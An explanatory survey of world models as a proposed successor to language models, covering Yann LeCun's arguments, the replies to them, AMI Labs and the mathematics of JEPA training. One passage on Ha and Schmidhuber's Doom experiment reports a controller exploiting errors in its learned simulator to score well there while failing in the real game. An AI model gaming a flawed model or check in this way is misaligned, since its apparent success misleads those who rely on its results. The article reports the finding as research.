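# World Models as a Proposed Successor to Language Models: Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures, AMI Labs and the Pace of a Change of Paradigm

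## Language models, world models and the question of succession

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a learned model that predicts how the state of an environment changes, often as a result of an action. A language model is a neural network that learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on language models. Yann LeCun, a French-American computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, argues that language models will not reach human-level intelligence and that systems built around world models will replace them. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to build such systems at a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs). He favours the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a network that predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of the image or sound itself.

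### How a language model learns

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the token that really did come next receives a higher probability. The probability of a whole text is then the product of these single steps:

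p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

To produce text, a program draws one token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the longer text. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes how developers do this first stage of training on text from across the internet, then follow it with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model tries answers or actions, and training makes the model more likely to produce those that earn a reward, for instance because human raters preferred them or a program passed its tests. The finished model answers questions and writes code. With access to a browser or other software, it also works as an agent, carrying out multi-step tasks.

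The first stage does not require people to label the data. An older kind of image classifier learned from photographs that people had marked "cat" or "dog", whereas a language model learns to predict the next token, and the text itself supplies the right answer. This is called self-supervised learning. It also works when a training program hides part of a picture, or the next second of a video, and has the network fill the gap. LeCun accepts this method but disputes what the network should predict. In slides for a September 2025 talk, LeCun (2025) wrote that self-supervised learning "works great", but that generating the missing part in full succeeds only for text and other data made of discrete symbols.

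His answer depends on the idea of a representation, also called an embedding. This is the list of numbers that part of a network, the encoder, produces from an input such as an image, a video clip or a sentence. A useful representation keeps what later computation needs and drops the rest. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) illustrates this with a robot vacuum cleaner. Its camera takes in a whole living room, but the robot's position on a simple floor plan is enough to decide where it should drive next, so the representation can leave out details such as the pattern on the curtains.

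### Predicting the result of an action

*Solaris* (2026), a paper on simulating the video game Minecraft, defines a world model as one that takes an observation and a chosen action and predicts the resulting state. For example, a driver who comes to a bend too fast brakes because she knows she would skid, without having to try it. LeCun uses much the same example, which Chatellier (2026) quotes at length in *From language models to world models*, an article for the French data protection authority. A self-driving system that learns by trial and error may need thousands of attempts before it slows down for corners. People largely avoid fatal errors while learning to drive, because they already have an intuitive grasp of physics.

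The distinction can be stated exactly in Zhu's notation, where hₜ is everything an agent has observed and done up to time t, aₜ is its next action, g is its task and oₜ₊₁ is its next observation. A policy, π(aₜ | hₜ, g), uses the history and the task to choose an action, while a world model, p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ), uses the history and an action to predict the next observation. An agent with only a policy reacts, but one that also has a world model can compare actions before taking one. For example, it can predict the results of braking and of holding its speed, then choose the action whose result better suits the task.

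Much of the world model's appeal is that it does not include the goal g. A driver who is late for work and one who wants a smooth ride can use the same knowledge of how cars behave on bends. Oh (2026) makes the general point in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* that one model of the environment can support many tasks, because a new task requires a new goal or reward but no change to the learned dynamics. This assumes that the model's predictions are accurate in the situations the new task leads to, and early experiments showed how important this accuracy is.

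### The history of the idea

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism carrying a small-scale model of reality in its head could try out options there before acting. Several machine versions of this idea appeared around 1990. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies two papers from that year as independent origins of the modern world model and notes that they did not cite each other. In one, Richard Sutton described Dyna, a program that learns a model of its environment and practises on experience simulated by that model. In the other, Jürgen Schmidhuber described a similar scheme using recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from step to step. Schmidhuber's later overview, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), explains that one network, the controller, chooses actions, while another learns to predict the controller's next inputs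 from its past inputs and actions. The system can then plan by searching for a sequence of actions with a good predicted outcome.

People often credit Schmidhuber with bringing the term "world model" into machine learning, but a conference paper by Thrun, Möller and Linden, *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, also used the term in 1990. The paper described using a chain of learned models to improve plans for a robotics task and for balancing a pole. Schmidhuber's own overview lists related work going back to 1981.

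*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) popularized the term. Its agent had three parts. An encoder compressed each frame of a car-racing game into 32 numbers. A recurrent network predicted the next 32 numbers from the current ones and the action. A controller with only 867 parameters steered, accelerated and braked. The encoder and the recurrent network learned from 10,000 runs of random driving, without access to the score. Over 100 trials the agent averaged 906 points, above the 900 needed to solve the game. When the controller received only the compressed image, without input from the recurrent network, the average fell to 632 and the car wobbled through the corners.

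In their other experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller entirely inside the predictor's simulation of a scene from the game Doom, in which the player must dodge fireballs. Moved to the real game, the controller survived for about 1,100 time steps on average, against the 750 required. But in early trials it had found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. Ha and Schmidhuber could set how random the simulation was, and at the lowest setting the controller scored 2,086 out of a possible 2,100 in the simulation but 193 in the real game, slightly worse than random play at 210. A higher setting made the simulation harder to exploit and gave the best result in the real game. These are small games, and the scores varied a great deal between runs, but the problem is general. Any agent that searches for actions that look good in a learned model will tend to find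 the places where the model is wrong.

In June 2022 LeCun (2022) published a much more ambitious position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. It proposed an architecture for machines that learn, reason and plan as animals and people do, with a configurable world model as one of its central parts. Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 encoder learned by compressing each frame and then reconstructing it, so training rewarded it for keeping visual detail whether or not the detail mattered. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) drops the reconstruction step. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains his reason with the example of a driver, who has to anticipate what the surrounding cars will do but doesn't need to predict the position of each leaf on the trees beside the road.

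LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, where he had worked since 2013. On 19 November 2025 he told colleagues that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company, according to a memo in Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). In a public post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), he described the company's aim as "the next big revolution in AI".

### Three meanings of one term

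By the time LeCun left, "world model" had become a fashionable but loosely used term. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no universally accepted definition. Li and colleagues, writing about research on the internal workings of neural networks, recall heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. The term refers to at least three different things, and LeCun's claim sounds quite different depending on which one a listener has in mind.

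LeCun uses "world model" to mean a predictor that works in representation space. If zₜ represents the present situation, the model estimates p(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ), the probability of the next representation given the current one and an action aₜ. The output is a list of numbers, not video, and a planning program can compare it with the representation of a goal. The game-playing agents of 2018 also made their predictions in such a space, though they had learned their representations by reconstructing their input.

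A generative world model produces what would be seen, as video frames or a 3D scene. Examples include Google DeepMind's Genie 2, which renders playable game-like environments, and Marble, a 3D scene generator from World Labs, the company co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Which systems qualify is disputed. Chatellier does not count OpenAI's Sora or Google DeepMind's Veo as world models, because their videos are fixed and a user cannot test what a different action would have led to. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) also says that producing plausible video is not enough, though most of the models it reviews are video generators. Responding to actions seems the right test, because a system that does so predicts their results, whatever form its output takes, whereas one that ignores actions can be of only limited help in choosing between them.

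Most published work on world models has focused on generation. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) classified 163 papers that built world models between 2018 and June 2026. A hundred of them used the two main techniques for generating video, 29 modelled dynamics in a compact learned state, and five were JEPAs. The JEPA count understates LeCun's side because the selection left out research on representations that did not involve actions, which includes much of the JEPA work. Even so, he is in a minority among people who build world models, as well as in the wider field.

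The remaining meaning of "world model" is knowledge of the world inside a language model. Researchers look for this knowledge in a network trained only to continue sequences, rather than building a world model deliberately. The standard example is a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from its internal activity, although the network had received only the moves. Li and colleagues propose a strict test for such findings. A simple function, such as a linear one, must recover the state of the world from the network's internal numbers, and an equally simple function must fail to recover it from the raw input. The second condition matters because plain statistics of which words occur together already contain a rough map of the world's geography, so the network's own computation may contribute little to a map found inside a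 language model.

The test also deliberately leaves out whether a network can predict what an action would do to the state of the world. It covers only whether the network represents that state, so a language model could pass and still be a poor guide to action. Zhu expects language models to pick up some knowledge of consequences, because their training text is full of people doing things and of what happened next, and reports that further training on records of interaction improves this knowledge. Zhu also cautions that ordinary training on text does not guarantee reliable predictions for unfamiliar actions or over long stretches of time. If this implicit knowledge can extend far enough, language models already contain what LeCun wants to build separately, and the case for replacing them is much weaker.

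### What succession would mean, and how fast it might come

According to Chatellier, LeCun told the newspaper *Le Monde* in January 2026 that an AI that understands the physical world would be the field's third revolution, after deep learning and chatbots. This is a claim about succession, which would require world models to replace language models in most of their uses, including writing, programming, research and running software agents. If world models came to control most factory robots while language models still did office work, LeCun would have founded an important branch of engineering, but world models would not have succeeded language models. The same would be true if a language model ran the system and only occasionally used a world model as a tool, like a calculator.

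Real systems may not fit neatly into either category. Language models are already being used for physical tasks, where world models should have their best chance. Zhu cites recent studies that used general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude, to control robots. Zhu also shows that a single network trained on sequences of observations and actions can learn a policy and a world model together through next-token prediction, the method used to train language models. For such hybrids, the fairest test of succession is probably the source of their ability. Succession would mean that the most capable general systems got most of their ability from learning to predict the world in an abstract representation, with text prediction playing a minor role.

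If world models do overtake language models, they could do so gradually or suddenly. In a gradual climb, world models would gain abilities in visible steps over years before they rivalled language models. For example, they might first handle unfamiliar objects reliably, later manage household jobs lasting an hour, and only then compete at programming or research. In a sudden overtaking, they would go from clearly behind language models to clearly ahead within months or a year or two. Both definitions are relative to language models, which will also improve, so world models could get better every year without narrowing the gap.

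If world models improved gradually, researchers and governments would have years to notice new abilities, test them on weaker systems and adapt safeguards and laws designed for language models. They would have only months to do this work if world models suddenly overtook language models, and they would be doing it on systems whose predictions are lists of numbers that nobody can read directly.

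## LeCun's case against language models, and the answers to it

World models can replace language models only if language models stop short of human-level intelligence. LeCun has four main reasons for expecting this: text contains too little data, errors build up in long answers, language models do not really plan, and next-token prediction suits only data made of symbols. Some of these arguments are much stronger than others, and he has changed how he uses them since 2022.

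### The child and the library

LeCun's best-known argument compares two quantities of data. A large language model trains on up to about 3 × 10¹³ tokens, which is close to all the text publicly available on the internet. Each token takes about 3 bytes to store:

3 × 10¹³ tokens × 3 bytes = 9 × 10¹³ bytes

A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second:

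16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁶ bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

Both come to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal Sina (新浪网), gives the calculation in nearly this form. In *AI for the Real World*, an interview from the first half of 2026, Gamble reports that the 2 megabytes come from about a million nerve fibres in each eye, each carrying about one byte a second. LeCun adds that a person would need some 400,000 years to read all that text, and concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

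In a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun estimated that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second and that the training text came to about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which gave the child some fifty times as much data as the model. Since then he has cut his estimate of the visual rate to a tenth, and the training text has grown more than fourfold, so the two amounts are now about equal. That equality does not show that there is too little text, and the argument also needs the premise that the eye supplies something text does not.

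One reply is that visual data are highly redundant. A child in a cot may look at the same ceiling for ten minutes, taking in 2 megabytes a second. LeCun's figure already allows for some of this redundancy. In 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, an edited Chinese transcript of his September 2026 keynote at the computer vision conference ECCV, he explains that each retina compresses the signals of 60 to 100 million light-sensitive cells into a million nerve fibres. But the retina cannot remove the repetition between one afternoon in the living room and the next. However, self-supervised learning depends on redundancy, because a network can only fill in a missing part of the data if the rest contains clues to it. Redundancy therefore makes the child's 10¹⁴ bytes less useful for learning than their number suggests, but they are still far from useless.

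A more damaging reply is that bytes do not measure useful information. In the same keynote, LeCun said that infants take about nine months to grasp that unsupported objects fall. At the rates he gave, they take in around 2 × 10¹³ bytes of visual data in that time. The sentence "unsupported objects fall" takes 25 bytes. The infant has also learned roughly how fast things fall and where to put a hand to catch them, which the sentence does not convey. But text can also condense far more than one person could observe. A researcher quoted in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* points out that humanity took tens of thousands of years to get from retinal images to Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism. He meant this as a doubt about deep learning, which he had not seen do anything similar. It is also a reason to value textbooks, which language models are trained on and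 video networks are not.

Children born blind are another problem for the calculation, because they receive almost none of the 10¹⁴ bytes yet learn to talk, reason and find their way around. In the keynote LeCun spoke of what a child takes in through sight and touch together, and touch may well make up for much of the loss. If so, counting the bytes in the optic nerve does not identify what a child needs. Blind children show that intelligence does not require vision, but they are not evidence that text is sufficient, since they too spend years handling objects and moving about.

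The numbers are also a problem for LeCun's own programme. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reprints the summary of V-JEPA 2, a video model that his group at Meta released in 2025 after training it on more than a million hours of internet video. That is over sixty times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet the model is far less capable than a four-year-old. The child's advantage over machines is therefore not simply a larger quantity of sensory data.

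### Errors that build up

In talks from 2023 LeCun argued that models which write one token after another are "doomed". Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, with no way back, and that these errors are independent of one another. An answer of n tokens is then right with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.001, a model gets 999 tokens in 1,000 right. But an answer of 1,000 tokens is right only 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens less than 0.01% of the time. Because the decline is exponential, a somewhat better model would only postpone it.

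The weak point is "with no way back". People who write long documents make mistakes constantly, and they go back and correct them. If a model catches and repairs 99% of its errors, the rate that matters falls from 0.001 to 0.00001:

| Errors that remain, per token | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (no repair) | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 0.00001 (99% repaired) | 99% | 90% | 0.005% |

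Repair turns near-certain failure at 10,000 tokens into 90% success, but the success rate still falls as tasks get longer. At a million tokens failure is again nearly certain, so if the rate of repair is fixed, LeCun's argument still applies to tasks a hundred times longer.

Checking the answer at every stage changes the result more. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens at a time, an outside program tests each piece, and the model rewrites any piece that fails. If e is 0.001, a piece passes about 90% of the time, so it takes about 1.1 attempts on average. Errors therefore add about 10% to the work, however long the answer is. An answer of 10,000 tokens takes about 110 attempts instead of 100, and one of a million tokens takes about 11,000 instead of 10,000.

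LeCun told Fridman that it was a very strong assumption that errors are independent from token to token, and his argument depends heavily on it. A model could understand nine questions in ten and make no errors in answering them, but misread the tenth and get 1% of its tokens wrong. Its average error rate would be 0.001 per token, yet it would complete 90% of its 10,000-token answers correctly without repairing any errors, because all its errors would fall in answers to questions it had misread.

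However, errors that cluster are also harder to repair. A model that has misread a question will probably misread it again when it checks its own work, so a 99% rate of repair may be far too optimistic for self-checking. An outside check doesn't depend on the model's reading of the question. Programmers can run code, and mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean version is 17.4 million lines long, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). If each line took only ten tokens, the formula would give that proof essentially no chance even with 99% of errors repaired. The formula fails here because a wrong line in Lean can be tried again without losing the rest of the proof.

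Much of what people want from AI has no such checker. Lean can't verify a legal strategy or a treatment plan, and a bad one may do harm before anyone notices the mistake. So the argument still has some force for long tasks where mistakes stay hidden. But it applies to world models too. A world model that predicts ten steps ahead by feeding each prediction into the next also accumulates errors, and the usual remedy for both kinds of model is to act, observe the result and correct course.

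LeCun seems to rely on the compounding-error argument less than he did. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a dialogue published early that year in the journal *Daedalus*, he names three limitations of language models, and compounding error is not among them.

### Reasoning as search

LeCun now puts more emphasis on the limited computation a language model performs before it produces each token. The model passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token, so it performs about the same amount of computation for the last word of a nursery rhyme as for the first step of a hard proof. In the ECCV keynote, he said that no reasoning takes place inside the network while it produces a single token.

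LeCun uses "reasoning" to mean search. A person planning a trip to Paris starts with large steps, such as getting to the airport, and breaks them into smaller steps only as needed. She can imagine an option, see that it fails, and drop it. A machine with a world model could search in this way. Language models instead use chain of thought, writing out intermediate steps before they answer. LeCun told Gamble that this was "a very, very inefficient way" of pushing such systems towards reasoning.

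James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, objected in the *Daedalus* dialogue that developers can have a language model generate many candidate answers and use a second component to score them and keep the best. "It's a form of search," he said. LeCun agreed, and compared the method to programs for chess and Go, in which one network suggests moves and another judges positions. But he had already excluded such systems from his criticism, calling them "no longer pure LLMs" (large language models).

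Reinforcement learning strengthens this reply, because rewarding a model for correct answers can move some of the search into the text it writes. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model R1-Zero, trained this way without worked examples of reasoning, began to re-examine its steps and try other approaches. A model that tries a method, finds a contradiction and goes back is searching, and the text it has written serves as its memory. Each token still comes from a fixed amount of computation, but the model can use more tokens for harder problems.

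A "pure" language model does no search, but few of the systems that LeCun's rivals sell are pure language models. The complaint that their search is inefficient is stronger, though an inefficient search can still beat an efficient one if computation is cheap enough. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each of the several hundred mathematical results OpenAI released in October 2026 took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, at a cost of perhaps $100 to $1,000. No mathematician could write that much on the way to a theorem, but the price is low for solving an open problem.

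People may still do some of the planning. The psychologist Gary Marcus, another long-standing critic of language models, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that Alpöge guided the models for months and that they could not have found the Riemann proof alone. This fits LeCun's view that language models lack hierarchical planning. But Marcus's claim concerns a single project, and directing months of research is a much higher standard than being able to search at all, which LeCun says language models do not do.

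Another limitation described in the *Daedalus* dialogue is that developers have to train a language model for every kind of situation it may face. They can cover the common questions with examples from experts, but there are always many uncommon ones, and the model may suddenly answer those with nonsense. In his slides for *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University in April 2026, LeCun asks why AI systems can't solve a new problem the first time they see it by searching for a solution. They now do this in mathematics, where nobody had an answer to the open problems that OpenAI's model solved, so no expert could have put one in the training data. LeCun might respond that the model had practised proving things in general, and he said in the ECCV keynote that a system trained in advance for a task is only applying a recipe. But mathematicians also practise for years before they prove anything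 new.

LeCun's argument is stronger when he says that an agent should predict the results of its actions before it acts. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that almost no agentic systems can currently do this, and that acting without such predictions might be dangerous. He told Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of it. That is too strong, since a language model can usually say what will happen if someone deletes a file or drops a glass. But there is no guarantee that its predictions will be accurate in unfamiliar situations or detailed enough for controlling movement. A software agent can often do without such predictions because it can run a program in a safe copy of the system and look at the result, but a robot carrying a full tray cannot try a turn and then undo it.

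### Data that do not come as symbols

LeCun's remaining argument begins with a real difference between words and images. A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary because there are typically only tens or hundreds of thousands of them. For a small colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, the number of possible versions has about 473,000 digits, so no program can list the probability of each as the next frame of a video.

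The present frame also does not contain enough information to pick out the right one. LeCun's example in Gamble's interview is a pen balanced on a hand. Anyone can predict that it will fall once the hand lets go, but not in which direction. A system that has to predict every pixel must guess the direction, the shadows and the reflections, and LeCun thinks this spoils its learning. He says he spent about ten years on this kind of video prediction and essentially failed.

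The size of the number is not decisive by itself, since a text of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 also has far too many possible versions to list (10⁵⁰⁰⁰). Language models handle this by splitting the probability of the whole text into a product of single steps. A developer can treat images in the same way, by cutting each one into patches, replacing every patch with a symbol from a fixed list, and predicting the symbols one at a time. LeCun told Manyika that this approach "doesn't work that well". His better argument is that a model graded on every patch of a video has to devote much of its capacity to detail that hardly matters. Most tokens in a text matter at least a little to its meaning, but nearly all the unpredictable detail in a video of a busy street is foliage, texture and flicker.

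Multimodal models, which accept images or sound as well as text, partly avoid the problem because they can use visual data without predicting pixels. In a common design, an encoder turns the image into a series of representations, and the language model reads these alongside the words and predicts only text. According to the summary in Language Log, LeCun's former group connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model in this way and got the best results at that size on several tests of answering questions about video.

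But a multimodal model of this kind learns which visual details to represent mainly from the text that accompanies the images. Captions mention that a man is pouring tea, but hardly ever how far he tilts the pot or how the stream thins as it empties. If the model only has to predict text, training does little to make it keep such details, which are the ones a robot needs. This is probably LeCun's strongest argument. But it is an argument against supervision by text, so at least some of it does not apply to a language model that is also trained on robot movements or sensor readings.

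LeCun often overstates the point. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports that he told a Paris conference in July 2026 that language models were "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as video and industrial sensors. That is hard to reconcile with the recent studies in which general-purpose language models controlled robots. His main evidence is what AI still does not do. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while companies with huge amounts of driving data have not built a car that can drive anywhere without help. A ten-year-old can clear the table the first time they are asked, and no robot can reliably do the same in an unfamiliar house. These are real gaps, but systems built around world models have not closed them either.

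### How the claim has narrowed

In January 2022 LeCun told Fridman that no text explains that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year language models were answering that kind of question correctly. He had underestimated how much everyday physics a model can learn from text that never states it outright. His position paper that June made the more careful argument that scaling up language models would not be enough, because they work on discrete tokens and can reason only in limited ways.

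In February 2025, LeCun told an audience in Paris not to work on language models if they were interested in human-level AI. Language Log quotes his explanation from May that the field would not get there "by just scaling up LLMs". Because he said "just", his claim does not rule out systems that add something to a scaled-up language model, and developers were already adding reinforcement learning and search.

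LeCun's language was as harsh as ever in 2026. NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026) summarizes a January interview with *The New York Times* in which he said the industry was heading for a "dead end". At Brown in April he called the belief that language models would reach human-level intelligence "complete BS", and The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field* (2026) describes a slide that repeated, in red capitals, his advice not to work on them.

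But he was conceding more. In his Brown slides he granted that AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win the International Mathematical Olympiad, and asked why it still cannot clear a dinner table. He told Gamble that language models work well for coding and mathematics because reasoning in these areas consists more or less of manipulating symbols. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, also reports from the July conference that he considers language models useful and good with sequences of symbols. In April he was still asking in his slides why AI could not have common sense, but in September he allowed that it has a very basic kind, though one quite unlike that of people or animals.

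LeCun's position therefore allowed for the mathematical results of autumn 2026 before they arrived. At ECCV, more than three weeks before OpenAI's release, he said that training on text alone could not reach human-level intelligence, however well a model scored in mathematics and programming. On 29 October he and Randall Balestriero posted a paper. Its central claim, according to Cadot (2026) in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, is that a small, well-trained model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. That claim concerns how well a model represents the world, not whether it can prove theorems. At the end of November, ten days after the Riemann proof, 新浪网 again reported the comparison with the four-year-old, using an undated interview clip.

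Marcus (2026) takes a similar view of the mathematics in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*. He accepts that the new system might be a real step towards general intelligence, but thinks it might equally be a clever use of Lean in a field where a computer can verify the answers, with no wider application.

LeCun can fairly say that he did not invent the exception for mathematics and code after the fact, but it is a very large exception. Code runs most of the modern economy, including AI research, and a good deal of law, finance and administration consists of working with symbols under rules. If language models keep all of this work, world models will not have replaced them in most of their uses. LeCun's claim about "text alone" has also become easier to defend as it has come to apply to fewer of the systems he is competing with, because the leading developers now train on images and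 on the results of their models' actions too. The remaining disagreement is whether systems trained on such data should learn to predict the next token or an abstract representation of what comes next.

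## How a joint-embedding predictive architecture learns

A JEPA trains on pairs of related inputs, a context x and a target y. In Meta's image model I-JEPA, x is a photograph with some regions hidden, and y is the content of those regions. V-JEPA does the same with video. In an action-conditioned model, x is the current camera view, y is the view a moment later, and the network also receives the action a taken in between.

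### One training step

The encoder E turns both inputs into representations. The predictor P takes the context's representation, with the action if there is one, and guesses the representation of the target. The squared distance between guess and target is the loss, the number that training reduces:

u = E(x), v = E(y)

v̂ = P(u, a)

loss = ‖v̂ − v‖²

If the guess is (0.5, 2.0) and the target's representation is (0.7, 1.0), the loss is 0.2² + 1.0² = 1.04. A program then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change with each parameter of the encoder and the predictor. The program changes every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next batch of pairs.

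*AD-E2E-JEPA*, by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues including LeCun (2026), applies this to driving. Each action consists of three numbers: how far the car moves forward, how far it moves sideways, and how much it turns between two camera frames. To predict several frames ahead, the model feeds each prediction back into the predictor together with the next action.

*Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (Matoses Gimenez, Papuc et al., 2026) uses the same loss for a simulated robot that rearranges blocks, and concludes that an encoder trained without reconstruction keeps only what affects the next state. The loss favours whatever is easy to predict, which differs slightly from that aim because an easily predicted feature may be of no use to the robot.

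### Why LeCun does not predict pixels

A generative model that tries to predict "every detail of the future" will fail, LeCun says in an interview quoted in Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). A ball on top of a ridge illustrates the problem. It starts at position 0 and rolls to −1 or +1 with equal chance. If a network guesses position c, its average squared error is

½(c − 1)² + ½(c + 1)² = c² + 1

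This is smallest at c = 0, the top of the ridge, where the ball never ends up. A network that predicts pixels this way produces the average of the two possible pictures, which shows a faint ball on each side.

The averaging, however, comes from the squared error, not from predicting pixels. A network can instead assign a probability to each outcome, as a language model does with tokens, so that two equally likely outcomes each get a probability of one half. Modern video generators pick one sharp outcome at random. LeCun has to rely on his other argument against these systems, that they waste capacity on detail, and only experiments that compare the two approaches can show how much that matters.

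The problem remains when the model predicts representations. If the encoder records the ball's final position as −1 or +1, the predictor's best guess is again 0. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* that a predictor that gives a single fixed answer learns only the mean of the possible futures, so a robot may plan with a representation that matches no real future.

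One remedy is for the encoder to drop the unpredictable detail. If it recorded only the ball's distance from the ridge, which is 1 in both cases, the loss would fall to zero. This works well for the flicker of leaves beside a road. But a robot that has to catch the ball needs to know which side it went to, and the loss contains no information about the robot's later task.

The other remedy, which LeCun described in his 2022 position paper, is a latent variable ℓ, an extra input that stands for whatever the context leaves open:

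v̂ = P(u, a, ℓ)

During training, the program searches for the value of ℓ that gives the lowest loss. For the ball, ℓ can be −1 or +1, and the predictor learns to predict that the ball goes to the matching side. After training, running the predictor once with each value gives both futures. The search adds computation to every training step. The developer also has to limit how much information ℓ can hold, because if ℓ could be as long as the representation itself, it could contain the whole target, and the predictor could copy it without using the context. The ball needs only one bit, but nobody knows how many a busy street needs. The driving model of Zhu and colleagues has no latent variable and predicts a single representation for each action.

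### Collapse

A network that predicts pixels has a fixed target. A JEPA's encoder produces the targets as well as the context representations, so training can lower the loss by making the targets easier to predict.

Suppose the encoder multiplies the ball's position by a number w. One ball starts at 0 and moves to −1 or +1, and another starts at 10 and moves to 9 or 11. The best guess for each is the representation of its starting point, and the loss comes to w²:

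| w | Representation of the ball at 0 | Representation of the ball at 10 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An encoder can reach the lowest loss by giving every ball the same representation, which is called collapse. Collapse can also be partial, as when an encoder produces a thousand numbers that are all copies of one another, so only one of them is useful.

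The simplest way to prevent collapse is to use a pretrained encoder and keep it frozen, without training it further. According to the overview in *CF-JEPA* (2026), the world model DINO-WM works this way. The targets are fixed, so the prediction loss alone is enough. But the world model lacks any information the encoder left out, and its representations can be large and slow to process. Zhu and colleagues started from a frozen image encoder and added a small trainable network that cut the number of image patches sixteenfold and the values per patch from 1,024 to 256. Because the added network was trainable, its output could collapse, so they needed another safeguard against this.

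### A target that moves slowly

I-JEPA and V-JEPA keep two copies of the encoder. Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *MA-JEPA*, give the general form. The main encoder processes the context, and the copy processes the target. The program blocks the gradient at the copy, so the prediction error changes only the main encoder and the predictor. After each step, the copy's parameters θ̄ move a small part of the way towards the main encoder's parameters θ:

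θ̄ ← m·θ̄ + (1 − m)·θ

With m = 0.99, the copy closes 1% of the gap at each step.

The ball shows why this helps. Let the main encoder multiply positions by w and the copy by w̄. For a ball that starts at x and moves one unit either way, the average loss is

(w − w̄)²·x² + w̄²

Because the gradient is blocked, training can change w but not w̄. It can therefore reduce only the first term, by making w equal to w̄. Shrinking w further would raise the loss. Without the block, the two multipliers would shrink together.

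The protection is incomplete, because w = w̄ = 0 still gives a loss of zero. Suppose also that balls tend to roll back towards the centre, so that a ball at x ends up at 0.9x on average. If the predictor outputs its input unchanged, the best w is 0.9·w̄. The copy's multiplier w̄ then moves towards w, and both shrink round after round. A trainable predictor can learn the factor 0.9, so that w need not shrink, but this depends on how the encoder and predictor learn together, and no term in the loss guarantees it.

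The method also needs memory for a second encoder and makes training harder to monitor, because a falling loss may mean either that the predictor is improving or that the representations are shrinking. Hu and colleagues use a slowly updated copy of the encoder and still add a penalty on representations that vary too little.

### Penalties on variance and covariance

That penalty comes from VICReg, a method that Adrien Bardes, Jean Ponce and LeCun published in 2021. It requires the representations in each batch to differ from one another. Let sⱼ be the standard deviation of the j-th number across the batch and d the length of the representation. Apart from a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable, the two penalties are

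V = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − sⱼ)

C = (1/d) Σᵢ≠ⱼ cov(vᵢ, vⱼ)²

and the full loss is the prediction error plus αV + βC, where α and β are weights that the developer chooses.

If every input has the same representation, each sⱼ is 0 and V is 1, so the variance penalty keeps each number varying. An encoder could bring V to 0 with two numbers that are always equal, as long as each has an sⱼ of 1. Their covariance would then be 1, and so would C, which is how the covariance penalty discourages numbers that repeat one another.

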